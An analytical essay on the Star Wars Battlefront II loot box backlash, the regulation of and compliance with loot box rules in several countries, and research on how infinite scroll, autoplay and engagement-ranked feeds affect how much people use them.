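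On Monday, November 13, EA cut the price of the top heroes by 75 percent. In *Change will be a Constant in Star Wars Battlefront II*, executive producer John Wasilczyk said the new prices would apply that day and invited players to question the developers on Reddit on Wednesday. Luke and Vader now cost 15,000 credits each, or about ten hours of play at TheHotterPotato's rate. But the cut did not change the crates, and TechSpot reported Kamper's $2,100 estimate after the new prices were announced.

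EA backed down over the crates on Thursday evening, hours before Friday's worldwide release. In *An Update on Star Wars Battlefront II*, Oskar Gabrielson apologized on behalf of DICE, the EA studio that developed the game, and announced that the studio was turning off all in-game purchases. He said crystals would return once the studio had changed the game.

EA announced the permanent redesign on March 16, 2018, and it took effect on March 21. EA's *Revamped Progression is Coming Soon* explains that players now earned experience with a character, gained skill points as they advanced, and used those points to unlock or upgrade a card of their choice. Players could no longer buy cards or crates with money. From April, they could buy new appearances for their characters, choosing each item and paying for it directly.

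This change applied to all players, not just minors, and they didn't have to opt in. But EA still encouraged people to play more by giving out crates with random cosmetic items for logging in daily and completing timed challenges. The company also reported that during the launch quarter, with purchases turned off, fans spent twice as much time on Battlefront II as they had on the previous game. It didn't say whether this was a total or an average per player, and the new game was also three times the size, by Gabrielson's account. Still, there is no sign that playing time fell along with spending on crates.

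### What the revolt cost EA

Star Wars Battlefront II sold 882,000 copies in its first month, just over half of the 1.72 million forecast by Michael Pachter, an analyst at the investment firm Wedbush. That count excluded downloads, which Pachter estimated at another 588,000, according to a December report in Fortune (2017). Morris (2018) slightly overstated the failure in *Electronic Arts Will Not Sell 'Loot Crates' in Star Wars* by writing that the game sold less than half of the copies expected.

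EA's own figures show a smaller shortfall. On its January earnings call, EA (2018) said it had expected to sell about 8 million copies by the end of December and had fallen short by less than a million. A few hours earlier, it had told the Wall Street Journal that it had sold 9 million, but the reporter later said EA had given her incorrect numbers, according to MP1st. PC Gamer's *Star Wars* reported that EA's finance chief, Blake Jorgensen, blamed the loot box controversy for the shortfall. The previous Battlefront game, released in November 2015, had sold more than 14 million copies in its first four and a half months, according to Fortune (2016). Some analysts had expected the sequel to match that by the end of March, according to GamesIndustry.biz's *Star Wars Battlefront II disappoints with over 7 million sold*.

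EA's market value initially fell by $3.1 billion because of the controversy, according to PC Invasion. GamesBeat's *EA is weathering Star Wars* reported that the shares rose 4.8 percent in after-hours trading following the January results. With about 308 million shares, that gain was worth some $1.7 billion, more than half of the earlier loss.

### Why it worked

Battlefront II was not free, so EA lost a sale whenever someone decided not to buy it, even if that person would never have spent anything on crates. A free game that depends on a few heavy spenders loses little when other players leave. The player who complained about Vader had paid $80 before buying any crates, and people who had already paid for the game also felt that the price should have included Vader.

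The harm was also easier to see than in gambling. A slot machine player's losses fall mainly on her and her family, and she may blame herself for them. In Battlefront II, a player who bought better cards put everyone on the other team at a disadvantage, so even people who would never buy a crate had a reason to object. Players could notice this disadvantage in their first few matches, while gambling debts can take a year to build up.

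Players also already had a place to organize in the game's Reddit forum, where EA's staff read and answered posts. The forum's voting system combined thousands of separate complaints into one number that newspapers could print. The backlash came in the week of the release, when many people were still deciding whether to buy the game, so it put far more sales at risk than it would have six months later.

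Giving in cost EA fairly little, because it could turn off in-game crystal sales in an evening and keep the money from selling the game. A bookmaker who removed roulette from a betting terminal would lose most of what the terminal earned.

Disney, which owns Star Wars, may also have put pressure on EA, but the evidence is second-hand. Its reputation was at stake in the argument over whether a Star Wars game taught children to gamble. Fortune's December report said that Disney executives had reportedly pressured EA. PCGamesInsider.biz's *EA axes microtransactions from Star Wars Battlefront II for the time being*, citing VentureBeat, linked the suspension to earlier involvement by Disney's chief executive. EA's chief executive, Andrew Wilson, denied that the affair had damaged the companies' relationship, but that does not rule out that Disney stepped in.

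The order of events helps separate these forces. EA cut the hero prices and suspended purchases before the worldwide release, so it was reacting to public anger, the fear of losing sales, and perhaps Disney. By the March redesign, it had lost sales. Morris suggests that lawmakers may by then have mattered as much as customers, since Belgian authorities were reportedly considering treating paid crates as gambling and a Hawaii legislator wanted to ban them. But no law or regulator had ordered the redesign. The redesign comes closer to a market correction than anything that happened to slot machines or betting terminals, although public backlash caused much of the change.

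### Ultimate Team in the same quarter

EA was also selling random packs in its sports games. In Ultimate Team, a mode of its FIFA football and Madden American football games, players build a squad from cards of real athletes. Some cards come from packs, which players can buy with money or with currency earned in play. Better athletes help players win matches, so EA was selling a competitive advantage, much as it did with the Battlefront crates.

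Ultimate Team grew during the revolt. EA reported that FIFA's version had 12 percent more players between the game's launch and the end of December than in the same period a year earlier. The company's quarterly bookings from live services, which are mostly what players spend on a game after buying it, rose 39 percent to $787 million, a record for that time of year. EA named Ultimate Team and The Sims 4 as the main causes. Total bookings were only $29 million below the company's forecast, because live services made up for much of the weakness in Battlefront II. EA raised its full-year revenue forecast by $25 million.

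These figures cover only one quarter and include more than loot box revenue, since The Sims 4 sells expansion packs whose contents buyers know in advance. But if players had turned against random packs in general, the effect should have been visible in Ultimate Team that winter. Wilson told investors that optional purchases, when done right, offered players "a very important element of choice", and EA kept selling Ultimate Team packs in most countries for years.

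Players of the football games may have put up with the packs because they could ignore Ultimate Team and play ordinary matches with complete squads, whereas the Star Cards affected Battlefront's main online battles. It may also have helped that the mode had been part of the series for years, so people who disliked it had had time to avoid it or get used to it. A famous licensor was evidently not enough to cause a revolt, because FIFA and the NFL had licensed their names to these games too.

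On the earnings call, a Goldman Sachs analyst asked what EA had learned about building digital economies for games outside sports, and whether it would now concentrate on cosmetic items or still saw a way for card collecting to work in a shooter. He took it for granted that the sports games would carry on as before.

### From crates to battle passes

The revolt may still have changed other companies' plans. A publisher preparing a full-priced shooter in 2018 had just watched a rival lose sales and billions in market value, and could avoid that risk by selling costumes directly. Such decisions are hard to count because companies don't announce crates they decide not to sell. Paid crates didn't disappear, however. Morris noted in March 2018 that milder versions were widespread, and EA's redesign had removed only the version that caused the anger.

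Over the following years, more games adopted the battle pass, which lets players earn a series of known rewards, usually over one season, by playing and completing challenges. Games often offer a free set of rewards and a better set for people who pay. Dota 2 had introduced the idea in 2013, so Battlefront's players didn't create it, though the bad reputation of loot boxes probably made it more attractive. Publishers also liked it for commercial reasons, since someone who has paid for a season has a reason to keep coming back.

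A battle pass removes the gamble and usually limits what a player can spend on one set of rewards, but it can take more of her time. Suppose a pass costs $10 and lasts ten weeks, with 100 rewards that each take an hour to earn. Someone who plays five hours a week gets only half the rewards she paid for, so she may log in on evenings when she would rather do something else. A player who used to spend $200 on crates over the same ten weeks would save $190 if he bought nothing else in the game.

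## Loot box rules: published odds, national bans and measured compliance

Loot boxes remained common in other games after EA's retreat over Battlefront II in 2017. In February 2019, 59 of the 100 highest-grossing iPhone games in Britain contained them. Xiao, Henderson and Newall (2023), in *What are the odds?*, expected to find fewer two years later because publishers were reportedly switching to battle passes, but they found 77. A count in July 2024 found 81. The methods differed slightly, but the counts show no sign of a decline.

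However, the share of British 11-to-16-year-olds who reported paying for loot boxes fell from 22.9 percent in 2019 to 10.3 percent in 2022, and it is unclear why.

### Loot boxes and problem gambling

The case for rules rests mostly on a correlation between how much players say they spend on loot boxes and how they score on a questionnaire about gambling problems. Zendle and Cairns (2018), in *Video game loot boxes are linked to problem gambling*, found that spending rose with the severity of the problem. Average spending fell between the $20–$30 and $30–$40 bands for problem gamblers, and between the $1–$5 and $5–$10 bands for people without a gambling problem.

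Later reviews found much the same. *Loot boxes, problem gambling and problem video gaming* (2021) reports a positive relationship in 12 of 13 publications, with an average correlation of 0.27, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. Garea, Drummond and colleagues (2021) pooled 15 studies in *Meta-analysis of the relationship between problem gambling, excessive gaming and loot box spending* and got 0.26. A correlation of 0.27 means that gambling scores statistically account for about 7 percent of the differences in spending (0.27 squared). The relationship is consistent, but too weak to identify a problem gambler from loot box spending.

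The correlation could arise because loot boxes cause gambling problems, because people with gambling problems are drawn to loot boxes in particular, or because those people overspend on everything in a game.

The removal of loot boxes from the game Heroes of the Storm tested the third explanation. *Problem gamblers spend less money when loot boxes are removed* found that problem gamblers spent less in the game afterwards. If they had been overspending on everything, they could have bought other items instead. The drop was larger for people with more severe problems. But one version of the result was no longer statistically significant after adjusting for the number of comparisons, and a fall in spending in one game doesn't rule out a rise in others.

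Studies that follow people over time can show whether loot box use or gambling came first. *Scrutinizing the Gateway Relationship Between Gaming and Gambling Disorder* reviews five such publications on adolescents, all of which found that early exposure predicted later gambling problems, though the exposure included gambling advertisements and virtual currencies as well as loot boxes. Of four publications on adults, two found an effect and two didn't. Even a clear sequence would not prove causation, since a teenager who likes taking risks might buy loot boxes at 14 and visit a casino as soon as the law allows, without the first causing the second.

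Other differences between buyers and non-buyers add to the doubt. In July 2026, PsyPost's *Buying video game loot boxes linked to higher rates of problem gambling* described a study of people who already gambled. More than half of the loot box buyers had at least a moderate risk of a gambling problem, compared with about a fifth of non-buyers. But the buyers also had higher rates of depression, substance abuse and excessive online shopping, any of which might help explain both the loot box buying and the gambling problems.

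A rule on loot boxes could be worthwhile even if they never turned anyone into a gambler. If loot boxes take the most money from people who already have trouble controlling their gambling, that is a harm in itself.

The industry objects that most people buy loot boxes without trouble and always get something for their money. In 2017 the ESRB, which rates games in North America, compared them to packs of collectible cards. Britain's Gambling Commission concluded that it could not regulate most loot boxes under existing gambling law. These arguments made publishing the odds an attractive compromise, because it warns buyers without stopping sales.

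### What a 1 percent chance costs

Suppose a box costs £2.50 and has a 1 percent chance of containing the item a player wants. If the chance per box is *p*, she needs 1/*p* boxes on average, which is 100 boxes, or £250. Her chance of still having nothing after *n* boxes is (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>, so the cost varies widely from one buyer to the next:

- Half of buyers get the item within 69 boxes, for £172.50 or less.
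- About 37 percent still don't have it after 100 boxes.
- The unluckiest tenth need at least 230 boxes, or £575.
- The unluckiest hundredth need at least 459 boxes, or about £1,150.

Past failures don't bring the item any closer. A player who has opened 200 boxes in vain still needs another 100 on average.

Many games change this with a "pity timer," which raises the odds as a player buys more boxes. If the game guarantees the item on the hundredth box, nobody pays more than £250 for it, and the average falls to about 63 boxes. The guarantee protects unlucky buyers, but it also gives someone who has opened 80 boxes a good reason to continue, because the item is at most 20 boxes away.

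A published 1 percent chance may also apply to a whole category of items. Apple's App Store rule requires games to disclose the odds of receiving "each type of item." If a game puts 50 equally likely characters in its rarest category and gives that category a 1 percent chance, each character has a 0.02 percent chance. A player who wants one particular character needs 5,000 boxes on average, which cost £12,500.

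Xiao and colleagues found that Art of Conquest sold a £2.50 loot box in which one reward had a 1 in 125,000 chance of appearing. Getting that reward would cost £312,500 on average.

### Published odds in China and Britain

In May 2017, China became the first country to require game companies to publish loot box odds. Apple introduced its own rule worldwide that December, and Taiwan later passed a law too.

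Xiao, Henderson and colleagues (2021), in *Gaming the system*, checked the 100 highest-grossing iPhone games in China as of June 2020. They played each game for up to 40 minutes, and if they found no loot box, they searched videos and screenshots for one. They found paid loot boxes in 91 games and published odds for 87 of these, or 95.6 percent. They counted a game as publishing odds if it did so for at least one loot box, a generous standard given that one game sold 433 kinds.

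Many of the odds were hard to find. Only five games showed them automatically on the purchase page. Most games that published odds in the game itself put them behind a small symbol, such as a question mark. In one game, players had to ask a customer-support bot, which gave the odds only when asked in English, although the game was available in Chinese. Most companies that published odds on their websites posted them among news items, where newer posts gradually pushed them down the list.

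The British study used the 100 highest-grossing iPhone games of June 2021. In 75 of them, the developer itself sold loot boxes. Xiao, Henderson and Newall found odds for 48 of these, or 64 percent. Only one game showed the odds automatically.

To find the loot box odds in 8 Ball Pool, a player had to open the settings menu, scroll to the bottom, tap two buttons and then scroll through a web page. The game published the odds in two places, and two researchers who checked it separately each missed one of them.

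A short version of the British study, Xiao, Henderson and Newall (2022), called the difference between the countries "conclusive evidence" that legal regulation works better than the industry's own rules. That is too strong. The studies covered different games in different years, and Apple's rule applied in China as well. The comparison also depends on where one looks:

| Where the researchers found odds | China, 2020 (91 games) | Britain, 2021 (75 games) |
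|---|---|---|
| In the game only | 21 | 32 |
| On the official website only | 35 | 0 |
| In both places | 31 | 16 |
| Nowhere | 4 | 27 |

Adding the first and third rows shows that 52 Chinese games, or 57 percent, published odds inside the game, compared with 64 percent in Britain. China's higher overall disclosure rate therefore came entirely from websites, where its law allows companies to publish odds. The law probably did make companies publish the odds somewhere, but players who looked only in the game were no more likely to find them in China than in Britain.

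### Whether the odds change spending

In theory, publishing the odds could raise or lower spending. Suppose a player would pay up to £100 for an item and thinks that a £2.50 box has a 5 percent chance of containing it. She expects to spend £50 to get it. If she learns that the chance is 1 percent, the expected cost rises to £250 and she has a reason to stop buying. The same disclosure could encourage a player who would pay £300 for the item but had guessed that the chance was only 0.1 percent.

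There is little direct evidence on whether publishing odds reduces spending. Xiao, Fraser and Newall surveyed Chinese players and found that most loot box buyers had seen published odds, but only about a fifth of those said they had spent less as a result. Self-reported spending is unreliable, and the survey did not compare purchases of boxes with and without published odds. A company could test this properly by showing the odds automatically to half of its players and comparing sales. Xiao and Lund (2025) write in *Non-compliance with and non-enforcement of UK loot box industry self-regulation* that nobody has evaluated the effect of the industry's measures since companies adopted them, although the industry could easily have done so.

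Publishing odds may not have a large effect on spending. It helps players who have misjudged their chances, but does much less for present-biased players who know the odds and want one more box tonight. The heaviest spenders may already know the odds best. In one popular game, the top 1 percent of spenders supplied 26.3 percent of loot box revenue from mainland China, according to data cited in the Chinese study, so disclosure that sways only casual players would leave much of the revenue unaffected.

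The published odds also have to be true, and these studies did not test whether they were. In January 2024, South Korea's Fair Trade Commission fined the publisher Nexon about 11.6 billion won (roughly $9 million) for lowering the odds of random items in MapleStory without telling players. Players would struggle to detect such a change. If a game advertises a 1 percent chance but the true chance is 0.5 percent, a player who opens 1,000 boxes will get about five of the items instead of ten. A game with a true 1 percent chance would also produce five or fewer about 7 percent of the time, so even after spending £2,500 at £2.50 a box, the player couldn't be sure that the advertised odds were false.

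### Belgium's ban and the Dutch fine

Belgium went further than disclosure in 2018, when its Gaming Commission declared that paid loot boxes broke existing gambling law and threatened to prosecute companies that sold them. Some companies complied, including EA, which stopped selling the currency for its FIFA packs in Belgium in early 2019.

Four years after the announcement, Leon Xiao checked the 100 highest-grossing iPhone games in Belgium and found loot boxes in 82 of them, close to the total in Britain, where loot boxes were legal. He could also open some British versions of loot boxes from Belgium. In *Loot boxes remain prevalent in Belgium despite their “ban”*, an editor's recommendation of the study, Karhulahti (2022) adds that the share was also high among games rated suitable for minors.

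The figure of 82 probably overstates how widely companies ignored the law, because the sample was drawn from the highest-grossing games. A game that removes its loot boxes may earn less and drop off that list, and a game that kept them may take its place.

Some of the cases were also debatable. The study included simulated casino games, in which players can't win money, although the Gaming Commission confirmed that these are gambling under Belgian law. Karhulahti questioned the inclusion of Wild Rift, where players apparently had to buy a season pass and then play to earn the currency for the boxes. He warned against treating the results as conclusive evidence that the ban was ineffective. He pointed out that Finland has required cyclists to wear helmets since 2003 without fining those who don't, and helmet use still rose from 35 to 60 percent.

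The warning against judging a law too early is fair, but the study also measured only whether loot boxes were on sale, not how much Belgians spent on them. If EA's withdrawal saved former buyers of FIFA packs money, this count would not show it.

Publicity brought more compliance than the law had on its own. Xiao reports in *The Belgian 'ban' on loot boxes did NOT work* that Roblox and Empires & Puzzles took action in Belgium within weeks of the study's publication. In September 2022, the Gaming Commission called a general ban "difficult to enforce" and suggested considering a system that would allow some loot boxes under conditions. Its staff had to police hundreds of foreign developers with resources meant for casinos and betting shops.

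Compliance is easier to check in advertising because European law requires large platforms to keep a public record of ads. Petrovskaya, Xiao and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing the landscape of illegal advertising of loot boxes in Belgium*, searched Meta's records for 372 games known to contain loot boxes and found that 172 had advertised in Belgium. Only four had advertised in the neighboring Netherlands but not in Belgium, whereas many should have done so if companies were avoiding Belgium because of its law. The researchers examined up to ten recent ads per game, for a total of 1,574. Users had viewed these ads at least 4.5 million times.

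About 72.5 percent of the ads could have reached people under 21, who are too young for most legal online gambling in Belgium. Companies may not have been targeting teenagers, because an advertiser that selects all adults also includes 18-to-20-year-olds. Some of the games may also have removed their loot boxes for Belgian players, so advertising them was not necessarily illegal. Still, it seems unlikely that so many companies were paying attention to the ban.

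The Dutch regulator focused on EA, fining it €10 million over the Ultimate Team packs in FIFA. A lower court upheld the fine in 2020, but the country's highest administrative court annulled it in March 2022. The higher court found that opening packs was not a separate game, because most players obtained and opened them to build a team for the football matches, and it treated the whole as a game of skill. The decision was based on the legal definition of gambling, not on whether packs led people to overspend, and it made it much harder for the regulator to act against similar products.

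### Britain's eleven principles

The British government decided in July 2022 to let the industry improve protections itself, and said it would consider legislation if that failed. A year later Ukie, the industry's trade body, published 11 principles on loot boxes. Companies had until July 18, 2024, to adopt them. Mobilegamer.biz reported that Ukie had warned at the time of "severe fines" and removal from app stores for companies that missed the deadline.

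Xiao and Lund tested three of the principles on the 100 highest-grossing iPhone games, before and again after the deadline. They created accounts for a 17-year-old and spent an hour in each game. In the second round, they also bought loot boxes or the currency for them, in case the request for a parent's consent appeared only after payment.

| Games with loot boxes that complied | January 2024 sample | July 2024 sample |
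|---|---|---|
| Asked for a parent's consent before an under-18 bought loot boxes | 0% | 0% |
| Disclosed loot boxes on the App Store page | 9.6% | 23.5% |
| Published the odds for every loot box found | 13.3% | 8.6% |
| Published the odds for at least one loot box | 59.0% | 63.0% |

Eight to ten games with loot boxes told 17-year-olds that they couldn't play at all. Counting these games as compliant would raise the first row to 9.8 and 12.5 percent. But some age checks were easy to pass. Coin Master asked players to confirm that they were over 18, and the only button was labeled "confirm."

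The 8.6 percent is not comparable with China's 95.6 percent, because a game counted only if it disclosed odds for every loot box the researchers found. The last row uses a measure closer to the earlier test, and on that measure the British rate barely changed between 2021 and 2024. The fall in the row above it is only four games, which may reflect what the researchers happened to find in an hour.

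No one enforced the principles consistently either. Three weeks before the deadline, Xiao and Lund sent Ukie and the government a list of games that broke the existing disclosure rules, with screenshots. All the games stayed on the App Store. Of the 72 that had not mentioned loot boxes on their store pages and still sold them, 11 had added a notice when the researchers checked again. None of the 70 that had not published all their odds had since done so. Changing a store page takes a few minutes, so companies could not reasonably blame the cost.

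Two products, F1 Clash and the companion app for EA's football game, met both disclosure rules throughout. Their makers had helped design the principles. The advertising regulator had also ruled against both companies for failing to disclose loot boxes, and Xiao himself had made the complaint about F1 Clash.

Ukie rejected the study, according to Figueiredo (2025), and took its concerns to the government. It questioned the researchers' motives and method. Its main complaint about the method was that they ignored the phone's own parental controls, such as Apple's "Ask to Buy," which lets parents approve every purchase. Ukie has a point, because the principle says companies should introduce parents to the controls during start-up and "unboxing," which sounds more like setting up a phone or console than a single game.

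But a phone's controls often don't give parents the information they need. A child typically buys a currency such as gems with money and then spends the gems on loot boxes. The parent gets a request to approve the gem purchase but none when the child opens a box. The objection also concerns only parental consent, so it doesn't explain the missing store notices and odds.

Xiao has complained to regulators, so he is not a neutral observer. A peer reviewer found the study's conclusions justified but asked for less emotive language (review published with Dienes, 2025, *Self regulation by gaming companies for the use of loot boxes is not working*). His complaints may also have made the industry's results look better, because some of the top games had already fixed their disclosures in response to earlier studies.

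*Illegal loot box advertising on social media?* (Xiao, 2025) found that about 7 percent of the advertisements examined disclosed loot boxes. The sample included 188 ads for 63 games on Meta's platforms, according to GamesIndustry.biz's *Study finds most social media ads ignore loot box label requirements*. The paper on Belgian advertising instead describes the 7 percent as the share of British games that complied with disclosure measures. The figure measures compliance with advertising rules that predate the 2023 principles, not with the principles.

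Compliance was little better with an older warning label, "In-Game Purchases (Includes Random Items)," which the North American and European ratings bodies introduced in 2020. *Beneath the label* (Xiao, 2023) reported unsatisfactory compliance, and Xiao and Lund reported that 71 percent of popular loot box games on the Google Play Store lacked the label.

### Rules since 2024

South Korea replaced its industry code with a law in March 2024. Companies must publish the odds of paid random items in the game, on their websites and in advertising, and can face criminal penalties if they ignore an order to correct a violation. Violations have continued despite the stricter penalties. Xiao, Deery and colleagues (2025), in *Widespread illegal video game advertising in the UK and South Korea*, found many ads in Meta's records that did not disclose loot boxes. Because the study tested advertising,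 it can't show whether players find the odds in games or whether those odds are accurate.

Most of the other new rules deal with age. Since September 2024, Australia has given newly classified games with paid loot boxes a rating of at least M, which means "not recommended for children under 15." The rating is advice, so a 12-year-old can still legally buy the game and the boxes. In 2026, PEGI, the European ratings body, set a default rating of 16 for newly rated games that sell random items.

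A rule for new games takes a long time to reach most players, because old games dominate the market. Of the 83 games with loot boxes on Britain's top-100 list in January 2024, 66 were still on the list six months later. Companies can also keep adding loot boxes to an old game without updating its rating.

Brazil chose a ban instead of a rating. A law passed in September 2025 and in force since March 2026 prohibits loot boxes in games aimed at children and teenagers or likely to attract them. The law avoids the objection that a ban takes away adults' choice, but it raises the question of which games are "likely" to attract minors. A football game with millions of adult customers, for example, also appeals to 12-year-olds. Brazil will also need to enforce the law against foreign developers, which Belgium struggled to do.

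In the United States, regulators have relied on individual cases. In January 2025, the Federal Trade Commission announced a $20 million settlement with the company behind Genshin Impact, which it accused of misleading players about the cost and odds of rare prizes. The company agreed not to sell loot boxes to anyone under 16 without a parent's consent, to disclose its odds, and to let people buy the boxes directly with money, not just through layers of virtual currency. These terms resemble Britain's principles, but the US government can take the company to court if it breaks them. The settlement binds only that company, so its rivals can carry on as before until they face cases of their own.

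In March 2025, European consumer authorities published guidance on virtual currencies, saying that games should show prices in real money and should not make players buy more currency than they need. The guidance explains how the authorities read existing consumer law and does not prohibit random rewards. A planned Digital Fairness Act could go further.

Researchers have published little so far on whether companies follow the Australian, Brazilian and European rules, or on how spending has changed. Compliance is fairly easy to check, and much of the work on China and Britain required only a phone, a list of games and time. Spending is harder to measure because the companies hold the data.

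Lawsuits may make some of those data public. In February 2026, New York's attorney general sued Valve, the maker of Counter-Strike, alleging that its loot boxes were illegal gambling. Players can sell the items they win, sometimes for thousands of dollars, which weakens the usual defense that the prizes have no value outside the game. A ruling against Valve on that ground might therefore have little effect on games whose prizes players can't resell, even though people can overspend on those too.

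## Infinite feeds and autoplay: what they do to use

Social media users mostly spend time rather than money, unlike players who buy loot boxes, but social media companies sell advertising and so earn more from longer visits. Netflix charges the same monthly fee however much people watch, but someone who watches every night presumably has less reason to cancel.

### Removing the stopping points

When a website splits its content into pages, readers have to decide at the end of each page whether to go on. If a fifth of the remaining readers leave at each break, only 13 percent reach the tenth page. With infinite scroll, readers continue by default. They still leave when they get bored or are interrupted, but there are no page breaks to prompt the decision.

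Aza Raskin, who designed infinite scroll in 2006, wanted to save people a pointless click. He said on Masters of Scale's *I regret it* that he was thinking of blog posts and search results, where people who haven't found what they want will keep looking. He then recommended infinite scroll to Twitter and Google as a more efficient interface. But people who open a social media feed usually aren't looking for anything in particular, so they never reach a result that would end the search.

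Raskin now regrets the invention. In April 2026 he compared it on NPR to a wine glass that refills itself. He said he had written software to break his own habit after he noticed he was leaving dinners to scroll in the bathroom. He had earlier told the BBC that it was as if companies were sprinkling "behavioral cocaine" over their interfaces, according to BGR's *Insiders Say They Designed Social Media To Be 'Behavioral Cocaine'*. He also co-founded the Center for Humane Technology, so he speaks as a campaigner as well as an inventor.

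Raskin estimated that scrolling wastes something like half a million human lifetimes a month, though he said he didn't remember the exact number. An 80-year life contains about 700,000 hours, so half a million lives come to 350 billion hours. *Digital addiction* (Allcott, Gentzkow and Song, 2026) cites figures of over 5 billion social media users and more than two hours a day each, or at least 300 billion hours a month. Raskin's number is therefore a fair estimate of all the time people spend on social media, but it measures waste only if none of that time is worth anything.

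Autoplay removes the stopping point between videos. When a Netflix episode reaches its credits, the next one starts after five seconds unless the viewer intervenes. *An Experimental Study Of Netflix Use and the Effects of Autoplay* (2024) reports that Netflix introduced the feature in 2016 and added the option to turn it off in 2020. Autoplay is on by default, and viewers can change the setting only in a web browser, although 92 percent of the study's participants usually watched on a smart TV.

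Infinite scroll and autoplay lengthen visits, and notifications prompt new ones. A phone buzzes because someone has liked a photo, and the user opens the app to see who. Likes arrive unpredictably, so users who check for them are rewarded at irregular intervals, much like slot machine players. Leah Pearlman, who helped create Facebook's Like button and announced it in 2009, later became disillusioned with it. The Guardian (2017) reported that she had installed a browser plug-in to remove her news feed and hired someone to monitor her Facebook page.

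### Ranking by predicted engagement

A chronological feed shows the newest posts from the accounts a user follows. An engagement-ranked feed predicts how the user will react to each post and puts the posts likely to get the most engagement at the top. According to *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2023), Twitter's algorithm in April 2023 made ten predictions about every tweet, including whether the user would retweet it, reply to it, watch its video or stay on it for at least two minutes. TikTok's algorithm reportedly predicted how long someone would watch a video and whether they would like it or comment.

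The simplest way to combine such predictions is a weighted sum:

score = *w*₁*p*₁ + *w*₂*p*₂ + … + *w*ₙ*p*ₙ

Each *p* is the predicted probability of one action, such as a reply, and each *w* is the weight the company gives that action. Here is an invented example with only two actions, in which a like always counts as 1:

| Post | Chance of a like | Chance of a reply | Score if a reply counts as 1 | Score if a reply counts as 10 |
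|---|---|---|---|---|
| Friend's holiday photo | 20% | 2% | 0.22 | 0.40 |
| Recipe | 10% | 4% | 0.14 | 0.50 |
| Political insult | 4% | 8% | 0.12 | 0.84 |

With equal weights, the photo comes first and the insult last. When a reply counts as much as ten likes, the order reverses, although the posts, the user and the predictions are the same. The insult overtakes the photo when a reply counts for more than about 2.7 likes.

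The score also counts every reply equally. A reply of "how dare you" raises the insult's predicted value as much as a reply thanking its author, so a company that relies on the score can easily mistake anger for interest.

### Trials of autoplay and ranked feeds

The Netflix study recruited 76 American adults who watched at least three times a week and had never turned autoplay off. Half switched it off for 10 to 17 days, and the other half left it on. The researchers compared each group's viewing records with those from the previous six months. Relative to the control group, people without autoplay watched 21 minutes less a day, had sessions almost 18 minutes shorter, and took 24 seconds longer between videos. The time between sessions didn't change significantly, so there is no sign that they made up for shorter sessions by coming back sooner.

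The 21-minute difference is large for people who had been averaging about 50 minutes a day, but it may not be reliable. Both groups watched more than usual during the study, perhaps because taking part kept Netflix on their minds, and the group without autoplay increased less. With 38 people in each group, a few who happened to start a new series could account for part of the gap. The result for session length is more convincing because sessions got shorter in the group without autoplay and stayed about the same in the control group.

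One participant described how the effect might work. Having to press a button made them notice that this was their third press and therefore their third episode.

In a larger experiment during the 2020 US election, researchers moved a sample of consenting Facebook and Instagram users from ranked feeds to chronological ones. Guess and colleagues report in *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior* (2023) that these users spent substantially less time on the platforms and were less active there.

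The chronological feed also had drawbacks. People saw more political content and more content from untrustworthy sources on both platforms, though they saw less uncivil content on Facebook. Milli and colleagues note in discussing the experiment that people's hostility toward the other party did not change significantly over the following weeks and months.

Ranking may still influence opinions on other platforms. In an independent experiment on X, formerly Twitter, the algorithm affected users' politics (PsyPost (2026)). The ranked feed contained more posts from political activists and fewer from news organizations, and its users became more likely to prioritize issues that Republicans emphasize, such as immigration and crime (Digital Content Next (2026)). The researchers suspected that earlier studies had found no effect because the influence of a first exposure to an algorithm persists after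 it is turned off.

Ranking increased the amount of political content on X but reduced it on Facebook and Instagram. Results for one company's ranking system may not apply to another's, or even to the same company's after it changes the weights. Outside researchers can now test some changes without a platform's help. In *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization*, Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2024) used a language model to find hostile partisan posts on X and move them within the feeds of 1,256 people for ten days. This changed how participants felt about the other party.

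Researchers have tested infinite scroll less directly than autoplay. The Netflix study called for research on its effect, and two later trials added interruptions to endless feeds. Meinhardt, Rietzler and colleagues (2025), in *Scrolling in the Deep*, followed 72 people for a week and warned that users become desensitized to such interruptions. *Can't Stop* (2026), a week-long trial with 104 people, compared a reminder like those on TikTok and Instagram with two gentler methods. One gradually covered the picture and the other used increasingly strong vibrations, both reaching full strength after about three and a half minutes. Neither trial compared infinite scroll with paging, so the claim that infinite scroll raises use rests mostly on its similarity to autoplay.

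### Whether people want what the ranking picks

More use can be a sign of a better product. *Recommendation Quality and the Concentration of Consumption* (2026), which reports an experiment at Netflix, starts from the prediction that more relevant recommendations will lead people to watch more. There is little reason to object if people watch more because the recommendations suit them.

Milli and colleagues tested whether Twitter's ranking suited its users. In February 2023 they collected the top ten tweets from the ranked feed of each of 806 American users, along with the ten newest tweets from the accounts that user followed. The users rated the tweets in random order and said whether they wanted to see more like them.

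Participants rated tweets from the ranked feed higher than tweets from the chronological feed, but only by 0.06 standard deviations (a standard deviation measures how widely the ratings vary). If ratings followed a bell curve, a random tweet from the ranked feed would be rated higher than a random one from the chronological feed about 52 times in 100. For political tweets, the ranked feed's ratings were 0.18 standard deviations lower, and its tweets would be rated higher only about 45 times in 100. Yet Twitter's own experiments had found that people spent more time on the platform with the ranked feed.

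The ranked tweets also expressed more anger, especially the political ones, and made people feel worse about their political opponents. They made readers slightly happier as well as angrier, sadder and more anxious, so the algorithm seems to have favored tweets that provoked strong feelings in general.

Milli and colleagues then built a third feed from the ten tweets each person had rated highest. It was less angry and less partisan, mostly because it left out tweets from the other side and attacks on the reader's own side. Hostility toward political opponents stayed about the same. A company that ranked posts by users' stated wishes instead of predicted engagement might therefore give them a more pleasant feed that challenged them less. The third feed was drawn from only about 20 tweets per person, half of them picked by the engagement algorithm, so a feed drawn from millions could turn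 out differently.

Lukoff, Liao and colleagues (2021) surveyed 120 American YouTube users for *How the Design of YouTube Influences User Sense of Agency*. They found that autoplay and recommendations mainly made people feel less in control, while search and playlists made them feel more in control. All four features help people find something to watch, but search and playlists start with a choice by the user.

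### How much use people would rather avoid

The best evidence on self-control comes from *Digital Addiction* (Allcott, Gentzkow and Song, 2021), which reports a 2020 experiment with about 2,000 American adults. Participants installed an app that recorded their use of Facebook, Instagram, Twitter, Snapchat, YouTube and web browsers. The researchers tested two treatments, randomly assigning participants to get both, one or neither.

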